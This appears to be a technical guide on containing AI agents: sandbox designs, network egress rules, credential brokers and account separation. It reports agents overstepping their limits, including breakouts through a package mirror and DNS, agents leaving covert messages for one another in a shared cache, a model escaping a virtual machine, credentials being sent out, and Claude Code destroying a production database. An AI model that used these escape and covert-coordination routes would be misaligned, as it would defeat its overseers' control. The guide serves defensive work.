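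Amazon's Firecracker keeps the monitor small by emulating only a few devices. Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine so that container tools still work. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a similar sandbox for Macs, reports that AWS runs customers' code in Firecracker, as do the agent sandbox hosts E2B and Vercel. It rates small virtual machines as stronger than containers but does not rank them against Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the attack and nobody has studied the question properly.

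Products that use the same type of technology can differ in how well they isolate an agent. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, Firecracker as E2B installs it could make only 55 different system calls to the host, the tightest limit of the five products. Microsandbox, which also uses small virtual machines, had no filter on these calls. Delays in adopting security fixes ranged from zero to more than 471 days, and the version of Firecracker that E2B installed by default for self-hosting customers was 399 days old. An operator should check the age of each product's isolation engine before comparing designs.

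Sandboxes built on small virtual machines need virtualisation features in the processor, which a rented cloud machine may not make available. The programmer Simon Willison ran into this when he asked Claude to test such a sandbox in Anthropic's web environment, which was already a Firecracker virtual machine and could not start another inside itself.

A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, often with a display and many other devices. It can run nearly any software, and administrators know how to manage it. Each device adds code to the virtual machine monitor, and that code could contain a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, highlights a warning that even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gives an attacker more to exploit.

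A separate physical host shares no kernel, virtual machine monitor or processor with anything else. This also removes side channels, in which a program infers a neighbour's data from its effects on shared hardware. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna et al., 2026) reports that cloud providers keep different customers off processor cores that share internal state because of this risk. An agent on its own host can get out only through the network, a management interface or a person. The operator pays for a whole machine, busy or idle, and has to reinstall it to be sure it is clean. That money is wasted if the host holds the same credentials as the old machine and sits on the same office network.

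### Start-up time and running cost

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed several of these systems on one eight-core machine to compare them with Edera, a commercial product whose makers wrote the paper. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives approximate running costs for gVisor in a healthcare company. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) reviews older comparisons and mostly reports which option performs better, rather than by how much, because results depend heavily on the hardware and settings.

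| Environment | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Under 10 ms (goal in *Sandlock*) | Close to normal speed (also a goal) |
| Container | 0.57 s (*Goldilocks Isolation*) | Often close to normal speed; no second kernel in memory |
| gVisor | 0.68 s (*Goldilocks Isolation*) | 2–5 ms per new network connection; sequential file reads 20–40% slower (*Caging the Agents*) |
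| Kata | 1.9 s (*Goldilocks Isolation*) | Memory for a guest kernel |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s (*Goldilocks Isolation*); 125 ms in its specification | Under 5 MB for the monitor, plus the guest's memory |
| Full virtual machine | Time to boot a complete operating system | Memory for that system; processor cost varies with the work |
| Separate host | Time to boot, or to reinstall if it must be clean | A whole machine |

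The two Firecracker figures differ by a factor of about 19, probably because they time different things. The specification covers booting a minimal machine, while *Goldilocks Isolation* compared systems for running containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that runs every agent job in its own Firecracker machine, puts the boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Providers can shorten the wait by starting from a snapshot of a machine that has already booted, and Segarra and colleagues say production systems start customers' code in under 100 milliseconds.

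Even the slow startup time of 2.4 seconds matters little if the virtual machine starts once per task. It is 0.2% of a 20-minute task, and *Caging the Agents* puts a single response from the model at 0.5 to 3 seconds. Starting a fresh machine for each of 200 commands would take 8 minutes in total, compared with 2 seconds for a sandbox that starts in 10 milliseconds. It therefore makes sense to start one virtual machine per task and use an operating-system sandbox inside it if some commands need tighter limits than others.

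### Graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models, weaken several of these boundaries. Programs use a GPU through a driver, which is large and runs partly inside the kernel. A container with GPU access can send requests to the host's driver, so a flaw in that driver may be as useful to an attacker as any other kernel flaw. gVisor can also run GPU programs, and gVisor (2026) published a guide to running three sandboxed agents on a cloud machine with NVIDIA's drivers. But it has to forward many GPU requests to the host's driver, which gives sandboxed programs more of the access to the host kernel that gVisor is meant to limit.

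An operator can instead assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, with the driver inside the guest. The guest then can't reach the host's driver, but it controls real hardware that can access memory directly, and the host depends on the processor to confine that access. Nobody else can use the GPU while it is assigned. This also fits poorly with Firecracker, which gets much of its security from having few devices.

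Many agents avoid this problem because the model runs on its provider's computers and only the commands run locally. People who run a model on their own GPU can also avoid it by keeping the model and GPU outside the sandbox. Willison (2026) released three prototypes in *External sandboxes for coding agents* in which the agent runs outside and sends every command into a Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders and network addresses the user allows. An agent that trains models still needs direct access to the GPU, and it should have the whole device, or preferably the whole machine, to itself.

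### Throwaway and persistent environments

The operator deletes a throwaway environment after one task or session. A persistent one keeps its files and installed software, which saves setup time and lets the agent continue unfinished work. However, NVIDIA warns that code, secrets and intellectual property accumulate in persistent environments. After a few months, an agent's machine might contain tokens from finished jobs, customer records that someone copied to reproduce a fault, and old packages with known flaws. If the agent was subverted at any point, the machine also still contains anything it planted.

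Deleting the environment is the easiest way to recover because nobody has to work out what the agent changed. On a persistent machine, an investigator has to examine scheduled jobs, start-up files, packages and settings, and may still miss something. With a throwaway machine, recovery takes as long as starting a new one and fetching the code. The recovery point is the last work the agent sent elsewhere, such as to a repository.

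This works only if the replacement is clean. The agent must not be able to change the image that new environments start from, or a package cache they share. The environment also has to be new, and some services sometimes reuse environments that look disposable. Segarra and colleagues note that Azure Functions and AWS Lambda keep a container for later requests from the same customer. They also explain that a provider can safely start different customers' machines from one snapshot only if the snapshot contains no customer's code and nothing that such code could have influenced, and each new machine generates fresh randomness. Operators who run agents at different levels of trust can apply the same test to their images.

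Deleting the environment also destroys evidence, so operators should copy logs out of it while the agent works. Deletion doesn't undo changes the agent made elsewhere. If the agent put a harmful change in the repository, that change will still be there when the agent starts on a clean machine.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different environment for each of three products, and the choice depends largely on what the user can judge. On its chat service, claude.ai, Claude runs code in a disposable gVisor container on Anthropic's servers rather than on the user's computer, and the files are deleted after the session. This is meant to protect Anthropic's infrastructure, and to protect customers from one another. The design limits damage well, but it makes Claude less useful because Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot see the user's files.

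Claude Code, the coding agent, needs the developer's files and tools, so it runs on the developer's machine. Anthropic at first relied on permission requests, assuming that developers could tell what a command would do. Developers grew careless with these requests, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that allows writes only in the workspace and blocks the network by default. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Permission requests fell by 84%. This figure measures convenience rather than safety, though developers may pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them.

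Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may not be able to read a command, so Anthropic gave it a local virtual machine whose limits do not depend on anyone's approval. On the user's computer, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user or an administrator can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if Claude gained full control of the virtual machine. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* draws the same general rule from the three designs: containment should match how much oversight the user can provide.

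In the first version of Cowork, the agent's control loop also ran inside the virtual machine. The control loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the reply and carries out the actions in it. Running it inside was more secure because no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to exempt Claude from the isolation. Claude Code has such a program, and a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can cause it to run a command outside the sandbox.

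The drawback was reliability, because Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the control loop out to the host and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic describes the effect on security as minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network available to any code that Claude runs. Willison's external sandboxes use the same division. It's a reasonable compromise, but the control loop reads untrusted text and now runs on the host, so safety depends on the loop being unable to run commands except by sending them into the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, the programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, out to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some had to reach local databases.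 Administrators therefore need to treat each of these servers as software with access to the host.

Isolation caused a problem that Anthropic had not planned for. Companies run endpoint detection software, which watches programs on staff computers for signs of an attack. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect what runs inside it, because the isolation that contains Claude also blocks monitoring. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but it admits that reading logs afterwards is not the same as watching live. A company that depends on live monitoring should work out how to keep it before deploying a virtual machine. It could run its own monitoring inside the guest and send the results out, but an agent in control of the guest could falsify them.

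Anthropic reports that the standard parts (gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines) held up across all three products, while components it had written itself failed. This supports using established software, but the evidence comes from one company and covers attacks only up to the spring of 2026.

### The dispute over whether sandboxing suffices

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then found smaller incidents in its own tests. Some security specialists blamed how the sandboxes were built. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thought that an openly available model from 2025 could have done much the same with the right tools: "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes."

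TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* makes a similar argument. Its author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells environments for developers and agents and so gains if customers blame bad sandboxes. The article recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which scores seven parts of a sandbox from 0 to 4, including the network boundary and credential handling. A 1 means that the program inside can ignore the limit. A 2 means that the program cannot bypass the limit, but an operator could reconfigure it. A 3 means that the kernel enforces the limit irreversibly, and a 4 means that the protected thing is absent from the sandbox. Based on what OpenAI had published, the author gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2 but could not score the isolation of its machines, because OpenAI called them "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism.

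In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens commends both companies for disclosing the incidents but says the public cannot fully verify their accounts. He also says researchers need to build stronger sandboxes, work that he says some people dismissed as science fiction until recently.

A test in August made it harder to blame carelessness alone. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, escaped from a general-purpose virtual machine three times. Prompt updating was not enough, since the last escape came after the tester had rebuilt the virtualisation software from its latest source. A better choice of technology may still help. A comment under Schneier's post quotes what appears to be a later passage of the same article, in which the model crashed a host running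 Firecracker but failed to escape, though it might have with more time. According to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*, Trail of Bits recommends purpose-built isolation such as Firecracker, restricted access and rapid patching.

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes a problem that stronger isolation would not solve. During test runs, agents in separate sandboxes found that they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green imagines personal agents deployed by different people doing the same through email, Slack or shared documents. The instructions could then spread like a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next, without any agent escaping its sandbox. Green adds that OpenAI's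 researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though he has not seen this happen outside a laboratory.

Ptacek's side could answer that a cache every sandbox can write to is built wrong. That is true of a package cache, which the operator can make read-only, but the same fix does not work for email, whose purpose is to deliver text that other people wrote. Agents also have legitimate authority over things outside the sandbox, and isolation does little to limit how they use it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, says that sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and bounded authority determines what it may do there. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* would draw the boundary around every system that trusts or acts on the agent's output.

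Experiments could settle much of this. To find out whether well-built isolation holds, testers could repeat the Trail of Bits exercise on fully patched Firecracker and gVisor systems with no unnecessary features, and publish the configuration, the time allowed and the number of attempts. If capable models still escaped regularly, anyone running such models would need separate hardware. To test Green's argument, they could let soundly isolated agents share only email and documents, plant an instruction with one agent, and count how many others follow it and pass it on. A low count across many models and kinds of message would weaken his case. On present evidence he is right that isolation alone is not enough for agents that communicate, but those agents still need it, because a worm does more damage if each infected agent can also reach its host.

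### Matching the environment to the task

The booking company's agent works unattended and writes code that the pipeline will run. Its current virtual machine persists between tasks, so the company should instead start a small one for each task and delete it afterwards. At 20 tasks a day, the slow Firecracker figure would add a total of 48 seconds. The image should contain the usual packages, and only the company's engineers should be able to change it. These changes don't affect the agent's path to production through the repository and pipeline, because the agent has to deliver its work that way.

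The table gives a starting point for other cases. Where a task fits two rows, the operator should choose the stronger environment.

| Task | Data at stake | Environment | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short calculations for a chat user | Files the user uploads | gVisor container on a server with no other duties | One session |
| Coding with a developer watching | Source code and everything the developer can read | Operating-system sandbox, with keys moved out of readable files | One session, in the developer's own folder |
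| Coding unattended | Source code and whatever its installation can affect | Small virtual machine | One task |
| Office work for someone who cannot judge commands | The folder the user selects | Local virtual machine, with a copy of the folder elsewhere | Machine replaceable at any time; folder persists |
| Running strangers' code or reading strangers' files | Anything else in the same environment | Small virtual machine that holds no internal data | One job |
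| Training or adapting a model | Training data and model checkpoints | Whole GPU, preferably a whole machine, for one level of trust | Reinstalled before its level of trust changes |
| Testing a model that is good at hacking | Every system the host can reach | Separate physical host with small virtual machines inside, away from internal networks | Reinstalled after each series of tests |

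## Closing the indirect routes: network, credentials and shared services

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can touch directly, but almost every useful agent has to communicate with programs outside the sandbox to consult a model, install software packages and deliver its work. Each of these programs has its own connections and permissions. If the agent can make one of them act for it, it can reach everything that program can reach, even if the sandbox itself has no flaws.

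OpenAI's test environment had this weakness in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the containers had no direct internet access, so agents installed software from a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages. The mirror could reach the internet, and agents found flaws in it that let them use its connection. A map of this environment would show the route as two arrows, one from the sandbox to the mirror and another from the mirror to the internet.

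### The network

The safest way to control egress, the network traffic leaving an environment, is to refuse all of it and then allow named destinations one at a time. Blocking known bad addresses works poorly because anyone can set up a new address in minutes.

A firewall usually blocks every connection from the sandbox except those to a proxy, a program that forwards requests to other computers. The proxy checks each destination against a list and forwards or refuses the request. NVIDIA recommends keeping lists of allowed destinations short and specific, alongside a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that individual users cannot override. For destinations on neither list, it advises asking the user every time, because a saved approval will also allow later connections that the user never considered. When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to approve the request, so the proxy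 should refuse and record it.

Name lookups need their own rule because they can carry data out of the sandbox. Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS) by sending the site's name to a name server, and that name can contain data. NVIDIA therefore advises operators to let the sandbox use only trusted name servers. This may not be enough, since a trusted server normally forwards an unfamiliar name to whoever runs that domain.

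On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured name-lookup service. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, one of which asked for the capital of France. That query was harmless, but the agent could have sent harmful ones by the same route. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI then restricted lookups to a limited list of domains and record types (the kinds of information a lookup can return).

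OpenAI also found earlier cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Sometimes the monitoring had classed an attempt as a failure because the agent did not retrieve the information, even though its requests had reached outside services. Operators should treat any unauthorised request that leaves the environment as a breach, regardless of the response, because the request may have carried data out.

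### What an allowed destination permits

An allowlist restricts where traffic can go but not what it can do there. When Anthropic approved its own domain for Claude Cowork, it overlooked that the domain accepts file uploads, so planted instructions could lead Cowork to send a user's files to someone else's account. Anthropic could not remove the domain from the list because Cowork cannot work without it.

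Anthropic fixed this by checking whose credentials each request carries. Each virtual machine receives its own session token, and a new proxy opens every request to Anthropic's service and passes only those with this token, so a request with anyone else's key fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf, because such requests could turn an approved destination into a route to unapproved ones.

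Anthropic put the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. An operator who controls the host could run the same check there instead, because the host can also identify which virtual machine sent each request.

Checking identity does not limit what an agent can do with its own account. A code-hosting site that the agent needs for downloads usually lets account holders publish too, so the agent could post customer records there. The rule for such a site should specify the permitted operation and repository as well as the domain. Allowing only reads helps, but the agent can still put data in the address of a page it requests. If the agent only needs to read, a local copy of the material is safer than a connection to the site.

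Approvals also go out of date. Anthropic points out that a company can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at that version, while the provider of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after the customer has approved it. It makes sense for permission to use a remote tool to expire, so that somebody has to review the tool again.

### Credentials

In an internal Anthropic exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This is good evidence that limits in the environment have to hold even when the model complies with a harmful request. The request came from Claude's own user, so safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Either a block on the upload or a file boundary that kept Claude from seeing the credentials would have been enough to prevent this.

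Agents still need to use services that require credentials. A credential broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the secrets, makes this possible without giving the agent the secrets themselves:

1. The agent sends a request with no credential, or with a meaningless placeholder.
2. The broker checks that the current task permits this operation at this destination.
3. If so, the broker adds the real credential and forwards the request.
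4. The agent receives the reply and never sees the credential.

In a small worked example from ZenML, the agent's container requests a page from an internal wiki, and a separate container adds the wiki's token to the request in transit. Docker's sandbox product can fetch a secret from a password manager on the host when the proxy needs it, while the sandbox itself receives only a placeholder. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a commercial product that combines a broker with egress rules. Loganathan notes that keeping secrets out of the sandbox also protects them from malicious packages and keeps them out of logs.

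A broker prevents theft of a credential but not its misuse. If a broker had held the PocketOS token and attached it to every request for Railway, the agent could still have deleted the volume. The check in step 2 therefore has to cover the requested operation. The broker must also tie each secret to one destination, or an agent could get it to send the secret to an attacker's address. Because a broker holds many secrets in one place, it helps to keep the broker simple and run a separate one for each level of trust.

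The credential that the broker adds should be narrow. At the start of a task, the broker can request a token that works for only one repository and a few operations and expires soon after the task is expected to end. Cowork similarly gives each session a token with reduced scope, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own credentials.

A token that leaks at a random moment stays usable for half its lifetime on average, which is six months for a one-year token and 15 minutes for a 30-minute token. But a short lifetime does little against an agent that causes harm during its task. A token limited to the staging job would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, even if it had lasted a year.

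Sharing one credential among many runs removes most of these benefits. Suppose 20 agents each need a different repository, and the operator gives them all one token that opens all 20. A subverted agent can damage 20 repositories instead of one. The logs show the same identity for every request, so an investigator has trouble finding the agent responsible. Revoking the token also stops the other 19 agents.

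OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its package mirror. Agents used it to leave messages for one another there, which required no flaw in the software. After the mirror failed in early July, OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads.

### Shared services

The package mirror's internet connection gave agents a way out, and its storage gave them a place to communicate. To remove both, an operator can split the mirror between two machines. The first downloads packages from public sources, checks them, and copies the approved ones to the second. It accepts no requests from agents. The second has no route to the internet, and agents can read from it but not write to it. An agent that broke into the second machine would find only public packages and still have no way to reach the internet. However, an agent that needs a new package has to wait until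 a person or an automatic check approves it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went further and removed the mirror from this research environment. It has since recommended that developers test every service a model could access during training, including the cache of web pages, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI cut many connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then set its own agents to attack the environment, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI also said that the agents found no route they could easily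 exploit while hiding from its monitors.

These statements are compatible if the routes existed but were difficult or conspicuous to use. Even then, safety would depend partly on someone noticing an alert and acting on it. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. Other operators should include logging and sign-in services in the list of destinations and limit them as carefully as the rest. A log collector, for example, only needs to receive entries, so it can run on a machine with no outward connection, and a separate system can collect the logs from it.

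### Output that trusted programs run

A subverted agent can also do harm by writing something that a trusted program later runs. Researchers at the security company Pillar Security presented seven such cases at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, according to the SC Media column on agent boundaries, written by the head of the company. In each case, a restricted coding agent got past its limits through trusted software outside the sandbox. Pillar sells protection for agents, but NVIDIA's and Anthropic's experience supports the point.

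NVIDIA is most concerned about configuration files. Many coding tools let a project define hooks, which are commands that run automatically after an event such as the user sending a prompt. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, and a malicious one in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA therefore bans agents from changing these files, even with the user's approval, and only a person may edit them. By contrast, it lets users approve unfamiliar network connections. One likely reason for the stricter rule is that the person approving a file change sees a few lines of text, while the effect comes later and somewhere else.

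A shared folder can contain a link to a file elsewhere on the computer, and a program outside the sandbox may follow the link with its own permissions. Anthropic advises developers to find out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may use that path.

Build pipelines run more of the agent's output than anything else. The safest rule is that an agent's code runs with no more access than the agent has until somebody has reviewed it. The booking company breaks this rule by testing unapproved changes with the deployment role's permissions, so it should split the pipeline into two stages. The first should run the tests in a new virtual machine with no deployment role and no internet access, using a temporary database of invented bookings. The second, which holds the role, should install exactly the version that the engineer approved. The pipeline's definition has to be stored where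 the agent cannot edit it, or the agent could recombine the stages.

This change stops unreviewed code from reading customers' bookings. The company also needs an egress list for the agent's own virtual machine, which could look like this:

| Destination | What the agent may do there | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Send the conversation and receive replies | Session's own token, which the broker adds |
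| Repository | Read the code and propose changes on a separate branch | 30-minute token for this repository, which the broker adds |
| Package mirror | Download approved packages | None |
| Log collector | Add entries | None |
| Documentation | Read saved copies | None |
| Anything else | Nothing; the proxy refuses and records the request | None |

### OpenAI's network rules after July 2026

OpenAI's report on the incident describes a new network design that the company was still putting in place at the time of publication. OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over a single machine or even a whole cluster, and the design is meant to leave few or no paths outward if that happens.

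The design prohibits high-risk or untrusted workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or transitively, meaning through another system, as the agents did through the mirror. These workloads can get web content only from a service that supplies saved copies, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can request live pages case by case. The ban covers routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links, so OpenAI has to check what each connected system is itself connected to.

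Two separate layers of network isolation enforce these limits, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. OpenAI also requires that neither a workload nor a compromised service can change the gateways and firewalls that confine it, or create a new outbound path. Otherwise, an agent that gained administrator permissions inside the cluster could open the gateway. Anything workloads can still reach must be isolated, restricted or replaced. OpenAI monitors the approved connections too, partly for unusual volumes of data.

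Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions held all the time rather than for one job. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to its Astra models, which it thought might be exceptionally good at hacking.

The September incident happened despite this work, and OpenAI responded with stricter rules. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes an "offline world" for training and evaluation. The models get browsers and coding tools, but the browsers show saved copies of web pages. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks earlier.

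### How much a second layer adds

If a network control has a 1% chance on any given day of containing a hole that an agent could use, the agent would have a way out on between three and four days a year. If a second control has the same chance of failure and the two fail independently, both would have holes at once on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of days, or about one day in 27 years.

Real controls often have something in common that can disable both. If *c* is the chance of such a common cause, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each control fails for its own reasons, the chance that both are open is:

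*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂

With a common cause of 0.5%, this gives 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or about 0.51%. The agent has a way out on nearly two days a year, about 50 times as often as simple multiplication predicted. A third control with the same weakness would only reduce the figure from 0.51% to 0.50%, while halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to 0.26%. These numbers are invented, but whenever the common cause is much more likely than a coincidence of separate failures, an operator gains more from finding what the controls share than from adding another control.

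The calculation uses the chance that a hole exists rather than the chance that one attempt succeeds, because many agents can search for a long time. OpenAI makes a similar assumption in its report, warning that agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

Two controls are unlikely to be independent if they run the same software, since one flaw opens both. The same is true if one administrator account can change both, or if both read their permitted destinations from one file, since a single wrong entry would open both. Name lookups may also pass through both a proxy and a firewall if the people who set them up thought only about web traffic. After the September incident, according to Mediafax, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent that kind of access on its own.

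The booking company could run its proxy on the host and add a firewall in the cloud network. A different administrator should manage the firewall, with a separate list that neither the agent nor the deployment role can edit. To check that the layers are separate, the administrators could open one, confirm that the other still refuses a harmless test request, and then do the reverse. They would have to repeat the test after changes because, as OpenAI warns, several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine into a gap.

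Different kinds of controls tend to share fewer weaknesses. In Anthropic's exercise, a wrong entry in the list of destinations would not have exposed credentials protected by a file boundary.

### Which tasks suffer

The evidence suggests that an agent can do a lot of ordinary coding without the internet. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the network by default, and developers still face far fewer interruptions than they did before Anthropic introduced it. However, the drop in interruptions does not measure how many tasks failed because the agent had no connection.

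OpenAI thinks live internet access is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation," according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This is notable because many of OpenAI's recent models are meant for agents that browse the web. However, OpenAI is judging its own method, and a comparison of models trained with and without live access would be better evidence.

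Agents do worse on tasks that depend on a file nobody has supplied. In May 2026, one OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, and another needed a protein database file. Neither agent could get the files, and OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. Operators can avoid this by putting the files in the sandbox before the agent starts. Saved pages go out of date, so they work less well for tasks that need current information, such as today's prices. Agents that make bookings or send messages need live destinations, so their operators have to rely on narrow permissions at each one.

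Restrictions seem to disrupt research environments most, because their needs keep changing. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer as saying that thousands of researchers build, modify and test these environments, which use many different resources and tools. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its stricter standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It had to examine workloads one by one before restarting them, and Help Net Security reported that a significant number were still on hold.

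Complete physical separation would be even more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that research teams would have to work at the data centres, and doubted that the extra security would justify this. His objection applies less to OpenAI's offline world, which blocks the models' internet access without requiring researchers to move.

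Blocking an agent can also create a security risk. The hacking test that OpenAI was running in July had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The figures suggest that agents look for other routes when they cannot finish a task in the intended way. They do not show that egress rules caused the trouble, because some of the tasks may have been impossible for reasons unrelated to the network. Before starting an agent, an operator should check that the task is possible with the permitted resources, and should let the agent stop and report if something is missing.

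The proxy's record of refused requests also shows which destinations legitimate tasks need. Somebody should read each entry before adding its destination to the list. A stuck agent may request the same address hundreds of times, so frequent requests for an address are no reason to approve it.

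## Separating tiers and restraining destructive actions

An agent behind tight network rules still has the permissions its job requires, and one mistake with them can destroy a service. The operator can reduce the damage by dividing the infrastructure so that the agent's permissions don't extend to production, and by restraining any destructive actions it can still take. In February 2026, a developer who had done neither lost his production system for a day.

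### The Terraform deletion

On 26 February, Claude Code deleted the production system of DataTalks.Club, which runs courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, explains how in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was moving another website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes infrastructure to match a set of definition files. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

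Without the file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told Claude to find and delete them, and meanwhile copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked it, so the state file now described the production system. Claude then reported that it could not finish the clean-up one resource at a time and would run Terraform's destroy command, which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not stop it.

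The command removed the database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The automatic snapshots AWS had made every night disappeared along with it. The console still listed the latest backup as an event, but Grigorev could not open it.

Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan under which AWS promised to answer within an hour, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but its staff found a copy that he could not see. They restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. As at PocketOS, the data survived because the hosting company had a copy that the customer could not have found or tested beforehand.

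Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a set-up mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not why the destroy command reached production. That happened only because the old state file had been restored. Grigorev now keeps the state file in shared AWS storage, which should prevent more duplicates but not another deletion, because the file would still list the production system among the resources to destroy. Inexperience is also a poor explanation, since Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he teaches Terraform in his own courses.

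He had also put both projects into one Terraform set-up, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### Separate accounts

An AWS account holds resources, data and the identities that can use them. Google's nearest equivalent is a project, and Microsoft's is a subscription. AWS allows no access between accounts by default, so anyone who wants to share a resource with another account has to permit it explicitly (AWS, 2025).

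Separation within one account is weaker than separation between accounts because it depends on people writing every permission narrowly enough. A role that can delete databases often covers every database in its account, since someone would otherwise have to list the exceptions and update the list whenever a new database appears. A role in a separate account covers only the databases there. A missing exception within one account may also go unnoticed until the wrong database is deleted, whereas a missing connection between accounts makes a legitimate request fail, and someone reports it.

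AWS charges for what customers use rather than for the number of accounts, so most of the cost is administrative work. An organisation that runs agents could reasonably start with five accounts:

| Account | What it holds | Who can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work | The agents' temporary machines, and tests of unreviewed code | Administration |
| Staging | A test copy of the service with invented data | Administration |
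| Production | The live service and its data | Administration |
| Administration | Sign-in settings, network rules and the part of the pipeline that installs reviewed code | A few named engineers |
| Recovery | The backups and the rest of the recovery set | Its own administrators and nobody else |

With this division, Grigorev's new website would have had its own account. The destroy command would have failed on the course platform even with the wrong state file, because the new account's credentials could not have deleted anything in the old one. This assumes that Claude did not also have access to production credentials on the laptop.

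### Which way control may run

Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* describes the clean source principle, which requires anything that controls a system to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. Production must therefore be unable to change anything in the administrative tier or control the recovery account, although the administrative tier may control production and the recovery account may read from it.

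The rule applies to computers as well as accounts. If an engineer signs in to production from a laptop on which an agent runs freely, the agent may be able to use the engineer's session, which would let the least trusted program on the laptop control production. Based on the incidents it has investigated, Microsoft disagrees with some access-management vendors' claim that their software makes up for a less trusted device.

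NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* recommends that administrators "browse down", which means using a trusted device for administration and opening a virtual machine or remote session from it for anything less trusted. Malicious code in the virtual machine then has to break out of it to reach the device. A developer who administers production can treat a coding agent the same way, by running it in a virtual machine or on a remote computer and keeping the production credentials outside that environment.

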